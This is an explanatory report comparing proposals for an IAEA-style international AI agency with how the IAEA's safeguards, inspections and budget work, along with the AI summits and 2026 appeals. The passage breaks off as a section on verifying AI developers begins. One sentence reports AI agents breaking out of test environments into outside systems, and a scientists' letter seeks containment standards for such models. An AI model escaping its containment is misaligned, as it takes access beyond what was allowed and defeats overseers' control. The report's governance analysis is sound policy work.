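# An international AI agency on the model of the IAEA, and how the Paris and New Delhi summits weighed safety against innovation

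## Background: what the IAEA does, and what the AI summits are

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international body that would do for advanced artificial intelligence some or all of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. The IAEA, which is based in Vienna and has more than 180 member states, sets standards, inspects nuclear plants and helps poorer countries use the technology in medicine, farming and power generation. Politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed an AI counterpart since 2023, but none exists. Governments have instead held a series of summits, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continuing in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At these summits they have argued over how far to regulate AI, who should have access to it, and how much growth to give up for safety. The summits produce non-binding joint statements,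 whereas the IAEA's inspections are backed by treaties that took a long time to secure.

### Some terms from AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write an essay, debug a program or work through a chemistry problem without having been built specifically for any of these tasks. The frontier moves quickly, so a model can drop out of the category just because better ones have come out.

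Developers train such a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers like this number because a developer can work it out before training starts. A law can then set a compute threshold, say 10^26 FLOP, above which a rule applies. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better methods get more capability out of the same compute.

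An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for downloaded copies and cannot recall them.

### How inspection became a duty

The idea for the IAEA came from a speech President Dwight Eisenhower made to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed an international body to monitor the spread of nuclear technology and asked the major powers to work together on peaceful uses of the atom; 40 countries joined the programme that followed, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026).

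The founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, dates from 23 October 1956 and came into force on 29 July 1957. Article II requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

Under Article III of the IAEA Statute, safeguards (the agency's system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections) cover the material, equipment and facilities that the agency itself supplies or supervises. The agency may apply them elsewhere only if a state, or the parties to an arrangement between states, request them. So in 1957, a government that built its reactors without the agency's help and did not request safeguards would not have been subject to them.

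The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) turned this service into a duty. States began to sign it in 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

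The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation. They have voluntarily opened some of their plants to safeguards, and the IAEA limited its finding about them for 2024 to "selected facilities", allowing for material they had withdrawn from safeguards under the terms of their agreements. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty.

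Coverage elsewhere is close to complete, though it came slowly. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT still had no comprehensive agreement, 55 years after the treaty took effect. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the agency's Board that June.

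### Keeping the books on plutonium

Kristine Madden, who evaluates safeguards for the IAEA, describes them in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. Verification starts with the state's own paperwork. A state under a comprehensive agreement sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, plus the design of every plant that handles any. After that, a national office keeps the accounts and reports each change, and IAEA inspectors check whether the accounts are true.

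At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors mostly count. Fuel arrives in assemblies with serial numbers, so they can see if one is missing. Plants that handle plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid are much harder to inspect because there is nothing to count. The agency has to rely on weights and chemical measurements, which introduce error.

It judges the result against a unit, the "significant quantity": roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, with some allowance for waste. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Take an invented plant that turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel, and two versions of the same year, with all figures in kilograms of plutonium:

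| | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| Plus receipts | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Minus shipments | 390.0 | 390.0 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| Closing stock according to measurement | 128.5 | 121.5 |
| Unexplained difference | 1.5 | 8.5 |

At the end of the year, the staff stop the plant, clean out the equipment and measure the material there, and inspectors check a sample of the measurements. The difference between the books and the measured stock is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, even when no one has diverted any material, because powder sticks to pipes, scales drift, and two samples from the same batch give slightly different results. The difference can even be negative, which means the staff measured more plutonium than the books show.

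The difference therefore has to be compared with the measurement error. Suppose that the errors over the year have a standard deviation of 2 kg, or half a per cent of the 400 kg that came in. The 1.5 kg of the ordinary year is then well within what chance would produce. The alarm is usually set at three standard deviations, here 6 kg, and the 8.5 kg of the bad year is far above that (and more than a significant quantity). The agency then asks the operator and the state for an explanation. They check the records, measure again and search the equipment for trapped powder. The alarm doesn't mean that anyone stole plutonium, because a mislabelled container would produce the same figure.

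The method gets worse as plants get bigger. A large reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the measurement error is 1 per cent of that, one standard deviation is 80 kg and the alarm threshold is 240 kg, or thirty significant quantities. Somebody could take enough for several bombs without triggering the alarm in the yearly accounts. Closing the books every month helps a good deal. By the same simple calculation, the plant handles about 667 kg a month and the threshold falls to about 20 kg, which is still two and a half significant quantities.

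Detection also has to be fast, since a finding is of little use if the bomb already exists. The agency therefore sets "timeliness goals", which determine how often and how intensively inspectors should check a given kind of material. For highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of the fissile isotope U-235), the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within one month, according to a report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA (2026) later warned that the longer its inspectors go without seeing a stock, the greater the risk that the agency can give no assurance about that stock.

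### Seals, cameras and visits

Because the accounts are this imprecise, the agency also monitors the material itself. A tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, gives video cameras over spent fuel stores and seals on reactor components as typical examples. A seal can be broken, but not without leaving a trace, so inspectors need not measure the contents again at each visit. Some equipment sends its data out of the plant automatically, and in the year to June 2025 the agency approved the routine use of such links at reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

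On site, inspectors check the stock of nuclear material and compare the building with the design the state submitted, since an extra pipe in the wrong place could be a way of taking material out. If the agency decides that a state's information is not adequate for it to do its job, it may ask for a special inspection, a power it has rarely used.

The IAEA cannot check everything equally closely, so it allocates its effort using what it calls acquisition path analysis. Its analysts identify the routes a state could take to get material for a weapon and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The IAEA carries out its most frequent and intensive checks on short routes and on routes that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium. By mid-2025 it had used the latest version of this method to draw up or update plans for 45 states, and for almost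 all of them the expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell.

The analysis also considers routes through plants that a state may have kept secret, but the accounts, seals and cameras cover only what the state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a weapons programme that Iraq had never declared. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state can choose to sign. It requires the state to declare more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges, and gives inspectors "complementary access" to places that the basic agreement does not cover, usually at a day's notice. Inspectors can take samples there, and a little dust may be enough to detect nuclear material. In August 2003, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an electrical plant in Iran, according to CNN's timeline.

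On 30 June 2025, the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, and 47 others had a safeguards agreement without it. For a state with only a safeguards agreement, the agency can say that the declared material is where it should be. If a state has both and has carried them out faithfully, the agency can, after years of evaluation, draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", which Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) describes as a finding that "all nuclear material in the State has remained in peaceful activities". For 2025, the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union.

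The IAEA also draws no conclusions about some states. Thirteen countries with little or no nuclear material still use an old short form of agreement that suspends the duty to send an initial report and the agency's right to verify. The agency no longer issues findings on them. For 2025, it also could not draw a conclusion about previously declared material at several plants in Iran, because it lacked access. The full yearly report goes to the Board and not to the public. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked for the summary and its background note to be published.

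### What happens when a state cheats

Inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states that meets five times a year. The Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi has been Director General since 2019. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. More broadly, Article III of the Statute, as published in the United Nations treaty series, requires the agency to notify the Security Council whenever the agency's work raises questions that fall to the Council.

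The Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material the agency supplied, and Article XIX of the IAEA Statute covers suspending a member's privileges. These are small losses to a state that has decided to build a bomb. The agency finds and reports violations, but any real enforcement, such as economic sanctions, lies with the Security Council, so CNN's description of the IAEA as the authority that enforces the NPT is common but a bit generous. The Council's five permanent members each have a veto, and they are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. The Board has sent the cases of Iraq, North Korea and Iran to the Council, with very different results.

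### How big the agency is

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) counted 180 member states in July 2025. By the September 2026 General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, there were 181, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Participates in Global Nuclear Forum in Vienna*. Mehr News (2026), an Iranian news agency, reported that Grossi welcomed Timor-Leste there as the 182nd. More states have safeguards agreements than belong to the IAEA, because membership and safeguards are separate. The IAEA employs about 2,500 people.

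The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. Of the €436.1 million for running costs, nuclear verification takes €171.4 million, or 39 per cent. The promotional task in the Statute costs at least as much, though the agency is known for its inspectors. Nuclear power and science, the uses of nuclear techniques in development, and the management of technical cooperation together take €127.3 million of the same budget. The IAEA expected another €129.1 million for the cooperation projects themselves, most of it from a separate fund. These projects, among which cancer care is popular, are probably the main reason many members belong.

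The IAEA's budget is tight. The secretariat proposed raising it with inflation in 2026 and 2027, but the members agreed to keep it flat in cash terms, 3.8 per cent a year below the proposal. Meanwhile, Grossi wrote in his foreword that the agency was applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material. The agency also had no regular funding for a further €159.4 million of running costs in 2026 and would have to seek voluntary contributions.

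For that money, the agency's staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals. They also kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. These figures come from a video the agency showed at a safeguards symposium, as Xinhua reported in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

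### The AI summits

Unlike the IAEA, the summits have no permanent secretariat or inspectorate. The British government called the first one, and each host has since passed the series on to the next. Each host chooses the theme and usually the name. The summit was called the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Date | Host | Stated theme |
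|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI |
| Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris | February 2025 | France, with India | Action: AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | Impact: people, planet, progress |
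| Geneva | 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | – |

A later meeting in Paris, on 9 November 2026, issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This meeting was separate from the Paris summit of February 2025.

A summit typically produces a declaration, a joint political statement by governments that creates no legal duty. A minister can agree to one quickly, and a later government can drop it without notice. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and other states can hold it to account. Governments normally sign a treaty and then ratify it at home, often with a vote in parliament, and it takes effect once enough of them have ratified it. The IAEA's Statute needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from a group of five countries (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the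 United States), and it got them in about nine months.

Declarations are still useful because they are quick, put a government's position on record, and sometimes help bring about law. That process can be slow. In the nuclear case, more than sixteen years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the NPT taking effect. Treaties and declarations can usually be told apart by their verbs. A treaty sets out what its parties "shall" do, just as the IAEA "shall notify" the Security Council, while the governments behind a declaration tend to "affirm", "welcome" and "recognise".

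## What an "IAEA for AI" means: the proposals and their functions

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" want different institutions. Some want inspectors in data centres. Others want a panel of scientists, a group of countries that sell advanced chips only to one another, or a treaty that forbids companies to train larger models. The same label can cover all of these because the IAEA has several functions, and most authors model their proposals on whichever one suits their argument.

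It helps to separate five functions:

- In scientific assessment, experts review the evidence on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and report to governments. They have no power over anyone.
- In standard-setting, a body writes common rules, for instance on which evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) a developer must run before release.
- In inspection, outsiders check whether states or companies keep to the rules, by reading their records, testing their models or visiting their data centres.
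- Restriction of development means that a treaty or an agency forbids some AI work, or allows it only with permission. Training runs above a compute threshold are the usual target.
- Sharing of benefits means that richer members give poorer ones access to chips, models, training or money.

The IAEA sets standards, carries out inspections and shares the benefits of nuclear technology, but it restricts very little. Its inspectors cannot forbid a government to build another reactor, for example. An international body that could halt dangerous AI training runs would therefore need powers that the IAEA does not have.

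### The proposals of 2023

The best-known proposal came from three OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. The post was about future AI systems far more capable than human experts in most fields. They expected the world to need something like the IAEA for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could set safety standards, test whether developers met them, inspect systems, require audits, and limit how widely a model was deployed. They wanted it to leave weaker models alone and to stay out of national questions such as what a chatbot may say. They gave it no role in sharing the benefits of AI, although sharing the benefits of nuclear technology takes up a large part of the IAEA's budget.

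At about the same time, the Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, also proposed a treaty to set up an AI safety agency, with the NPT and the IAEA as models. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the member states could create one. He appointed an advisory body, which reported in September 2024. It advised against founding an agency at that stage and recommended a scientific panel, a regular dialogue among governments and a fund for poorer countries instead.

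*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues, separates the functions grouped under the label "IAEA for AI" into four possible institutions, each with its own precedents. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, much as Gavi does for vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models.

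Ho and his co-authors saw that these functions can conflict. A body that gives more countries access to powerful models may also help people misuse them, and a joint laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work. The IAEA has faced a similar tension since 1957, because the reactors it helps states run produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons.

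### Certifying countries

Only two of the designs specify in some detail who checks whom. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (August 2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, is one of them. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries and their regulators) and leave countries to oversee companies and models.

Under the scheme, governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each government then writes them into its own law, and its regulator licenses and supervises developers. The organization certifies a country if it judges the country's law and regulator to be good enough.

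The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes safety standards for flying. ICAO audits national aviation authorities but does not ground aircraft. An AI organization on this model might assess a country with one large developer and a three-person regulator that has never refused a licence. Its assessors would review the country's law and the regulator's past cases. They would not test the developer's model, but they could refuse to certify the country.

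Certified countries would ban goods from uncertified countries if the goods' supply chains involve AI, and they could also stop selling those countries specialised hardware. Trager and his co-authors suggested making both bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could then lose its own certificate, so the agency would need no power to punish anyone.

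Certification lets company secrets stay with the national regulator and requires only a small international staff. However, the organization can monitor a developer only through that developer's government. If the government itself wants to hide a project, certification gives outsiders little help, and the scheme doesn't cover military AI. The import ban would also be hard to draw up now that AI goes into so many products. A customs officer can recognise a chip, but probably couldn't tell that a spreadsheet program was written with an uncertified model.

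### Inspecting projects and controlling chips

The other detailed design follows the nuclear model more closely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency together with a Secure Chips Agreement, which would do for the agency what the NPT does for the IAEA.

It rests on national law. A company planning a training run above a threshold (he uses 10^26 FLOP) would notify its government beforehand. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need approval, as a company does for a rocket launch. Large data centres would report how their chips were being used, and independent testers would examine the finished model before release. A company that refused would not be allowed to gather the chips needed for a frontier run. He argues that the burden would be small because oversight could focus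 on five to ten very large companies.

The agency would harmonise these national regimes and check them. It would have the IAEA's double mandate, so it would promote access to frontier AI, for example through training and computing infrastructure, as well as watching over its development. The Belfield plan builds it up in five steps:

1. National AI security and safety institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models.
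2. The institutes share data, divide the work and settle on common methods.
3. Governments turn those methods into agreed standards at the AI summits, preferably with a permanent secretariat.
4. The agency monitors compliance, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and later by remote checks on chips.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of the largest data centres.

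He deliberately puts on-site inspection last. The IAEA got its model agreement for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, which he counts as thirteen years after its founding, and he treats inspecting data centres as a long-term goal too.

Under the chips agreement, members would penalise any state that the agency had not found compliant by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to it. The national regulator would clear a company's training run, the agency would assess the regulator and also examine the company and its data centres, and the chip-exporting states would act on the agency's finding. Belfield estimates that the restricted chips make up under 1 per cent of high-end chips and a far smaller share of all chips. A state cut off from them would keep its ordinary computers but couldn't build a frontier model. A stockpile would help only briefly,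 because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. A state that later came into compliance could buy the chips again.

Few countries would have to agree for this to bite. The supply chain for such chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many steps in it depend on one to three companies. He thinks a membership of US allies without China more likely than a universal one. That is a large departure from the IAEA's near-universal membership, and it would make the agency look from Beijing like an arm of American export policy. (His answer is that export controls already cut China off, while his agreement would at least offer a way back in.)

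Belfield also says that his agency and Trager's organization differ only in degree, since his mainly monitors projects and Trager's mainly monitors countries. He adds that ICAO and similar bodies have no non-proliferation treaty behind them. That is true of those bodies, but it exaggerates the difference between the two plans, because Trager's also allows members to withhold hardware. Both plans rely on a benefit that outsiders cannot easily get elsewhere.

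This is also the weakest point of his plan, which he says would be much less attractive if capability stopped depending on vast amounts of computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite export restrictions. The company claimed that R1 rivaled the leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. This one model does not refute the plan, since the company still needed many chips, but it suggests that the penalty would slow an excluded state down rather than stop it.

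Gomes uses the same evidence to argue for a different institution. He thinks that limits on open-weight models push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign providers. To keep access open, he proposes a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's. It would oversee safety features built into the hardware, so that countries could go on downloading models while outsiders checked how the chips were used.

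### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, gives priority to restricting AI development. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The coalition would also track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

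The limit is very low by current standards. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, a model from 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the limit. Existing models would stay in use, but no one could lawfully train a new one with as much compute as GPT-4. The nuclear comparison is with the NPT's ban on acquiring weapons. Inspectors matter because the two leading parties would not trust each other.

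Other campaigners have called for a prohibition without proposing a body to administer it. More than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Earlier, in September 2025, over 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed an appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signatories did not specify the lines, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

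### Starting small

Some designers have tried to make the first step easier. Mark Robinson's plan, summarised in a blog post by RCN America DC (2025), would begin with an agreement between the United States and China on AI in nuclear command systems, possibly by 2028. A UN-backed International AI Agency would follow once the two countries had built some trust. It would have a director general, a board of governors and about 70 staff at first. That would be enough people to run a secretariat and commission studies but too few to inspect many data centres, so the early agency would work mostly on standards and on keeping governments in contact.

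An essay on the National University of Singapore's website recommends starting with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies, because waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. The agency it proposes would give a permanent home to the network of national AI institutes, which already works on shared evaluation methods. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* calls for an observatory to give early warnings, a certification system and a UN convention, but only for a feasibility study of an agency.

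*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, divides the work differently. States would first sign a general treaty, then add protocols as they agreed on more. One protocol could create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, a joint research laboratory, and a mechanism for settling disputes. With a separate body for each function, a dispute over inspections need not stop the scientists from reporting, but states would have to fund and staff five institutions.

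### The proposals of 2026

Altman returned to the idea at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI internationally and respond quickly as circumstances change. The proposal he signed in 2023 was more specific and included inspections, audits and limits on deployment.

By September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into outside systems, politicians were making the case as well. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, the former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, wrote in TIME on 17 September that governments should manage AI as they have managed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases (Robinson and Üzümcü, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). Robinson later told Infobae that AI governance has no exact model to copy (*Mary Robinson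 reclama una gobernanza internacional de la IA*, 2026). She wanted safety tests, transparency and eventually a form of governance linked to the UN. She said middle-sized countries could start it and persuade the large ones afterwards, as they have done with some treaties. In November she went further, calling on Irish radio for a pause (The Journal, *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*).

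The largest group of governments signed up on 21 September, when Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint appeal. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and much of the press reported a demand for an AI agency with monitoring powers. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is worded more cautiously. UN member states are to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

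An institution that enables verification may do no more than agree on methods for others to use. Convening states has no close equivalent among the five functions, and it would require someone to decide which capabilities count and who measures them. The signatories left both questions open (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, but they put it among the protocols that companies should write for themselves and named no authority to enforce it.

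The appeal launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president signed; Finland signed twice. Some newspapers mistakenly reported 22 states. The countries included Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN but was open to other options, while Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

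Three weeks later, on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a much narrower plan. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking skills and to keep a register of serious incidents, which it should eventually make public. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models at first on machines with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes no power to ban a model and no sharing of benefits. This narrow scope is probably an advantage, because governments can agree on how to seal off a test environment without agreeing on whether AI threatens humanity.

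The most recent appeal came at the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He wanted it to include common safety measures, coordinated testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

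This is a step back from the agency Guterres had favoured in 2023. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that in his opening speech he rejected a single model for all countries and spoke of making national approaches compatible through shared terms and comparable assessments. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the hosts' closing document is a political appeal and that neither the US nor China had visibly backed it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline he set.

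The Bridgetown meeting focused much more on benefits than the other appeals did. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres had also proposed a fund for AI skills and capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung found no donors named in the closing document. Safety capacity is also unequal across countries. A UN official put the number of teams that can respond to AI incidents at about 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

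*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that French president Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, the declaration issued earlier that month, to gain access to markets. His argument relates to Trager's idea of using trade as a penalty. The Bridgetown framework has no such penalty.

| Date | Author | Functions | Powers | Members |
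|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders | Standards, inspection, restriction | Inspect and audit projects above a threshold; limit deployment | Not named |
| May 2023 | The Elders | Those of the IAEA, by analogy | For a treaty to settle | UN members |
| June 2023 | Guterres | Those of the IAEA, by analogy | For states to settle | UN members |
| July 2023 | Ho and colleagues | Assessment, standards, inspection, benefits | Divided among four institutions, one for joint research | Varies by institution |
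| August 2023 | Trager and colleagues | Standards, inspection of regulators | Certify countries; members restrict trade with the rest | Any state that meets the standards |
| September 2024 | Belfield | Standards, inspection, restriction, benefits | Monitor regulators and projects; members withhold chips from outsiders | Probably US allies |
| 2025 | Mark Robinson | Standards at first | Small secretariat and board | United States and China, then the UN |
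| November 2025 | MIRI | Restriction, inspection | Ban training above 10^24 FLOP; track chips | Coalition led by the United States and China |
| February 2026 | Altman | Coordination | Not set out | Not named |
| September 2026 | Norway, Finland and others | Standards, perhaps inspection | Enable verification; convene states at thresholds | UN members |
| September–November 2026 | Mary Robinson | Standards; she also wants a pause | Safety tests; governance linked to the UN | Middle powers first |
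| October 2026 | About 400 scientists | Standards, independent oversight | Containment rules; register of incidents | Not named |
| November 2026 | Guterres, at Bridgetown | Assessment, standards, benefits, independent oversight | Framework for compatible national rules | UN members |

### Models other than the IAEA

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually propose a different model, most often the IPCC. It has scientists review the published evidence on climate change but does no research of its own. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the science afterwards. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI, and the institute has made the case for an IPCC-like body. The argument is that governments have no reason to admit inspectors until they share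 a view of what AI could do, as they did with the atomic bomb in 1957.

Belfield replies that evaluations of actual models will settle much of that disagreement, so assessment and the first steps towards an agency can proceed together. Another difficulty is that the IPCC takes more than five years to complete a full assessment, during which several generations of AI models are released and replaced. The IPCC is also exposed to politics. Mary Robinson mentions in an interview with Infobae that governments are now quarrelling over its budget and the timing of its reports.

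CERN is the model for people who want governments to build AI together. European states founded the laboratory in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone, and the same argument increasingly applies to frontier AI. Belfield expects that the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and companies, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to one company or state.

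His project would be much less open than CERN, which publishes its results and welcomes visitors from everywhere, because a laboratory with dangerous models has to guard them. A joint project also does nothing about outside developers unless they join or governments close them down, so the plan would still need some of an inspectorate's powers.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) appeals to those who doubt that states will ever admit foreign inspectors to AI companies. Countries already let ICAO examine their aviation authorities, because their airlines want to fly abroad. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has even less formal power. It has no treaty, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) proposes it as a model for AI.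 In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff of the OECD offers another example, the International Energy Agency, which governments set up quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. She argues that governments should decide what a new body must do before arguing over where it belongs.

### What existing bodies already do

Institutions of some kind exist for two of the five functions. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members and a mandate limited to non-military AI. It summarises evidence without prescribing policy. Its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, according to IPS Journal. Besides its yearly report, the panel issues shorter briefs, which partly answers the complaint about speed. One brief stressed testing models in local languages,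 because models perform worse and may be less safe in many of them, UA.News reported. The panel's work is close to the scientific assessment Chatham House wanted, though it depends on what companies choose to disclose.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments that first took place in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in such discussions. The heads of two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, run the Dialogue's secretariat jointly with the UN's technology envoy, according to the United Nations transcript *Setting the Scene*. The Dialogue does not set standards, but it could prepare them. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work with the panel and regulators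 on a common evaluation framework for frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure.

Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Its stated aims were to promote joint innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and bring national rules and standards closer together. These aims correspond to the promotional half of the IAEA's mandate, with some standard-setting added.

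National AI institutes come closest to inspection when they test frontier models, but they mostly depend on developers' consent and answer to their own governments. No international body has the right to enter a data centre or stop a training run.

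## Whether an agency could verify what AI developers do

An international agency could probably track most large collections of AI chips, using methods that already exist or need only engineering work. It could not yet determine with much confidence what the chips compute. If a developer handed over a finished model, inspectors could detect some dangerous abilities but could not prove that it had none.

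Hopes of doing better rest largely on an analogy between chips and nuclear material:

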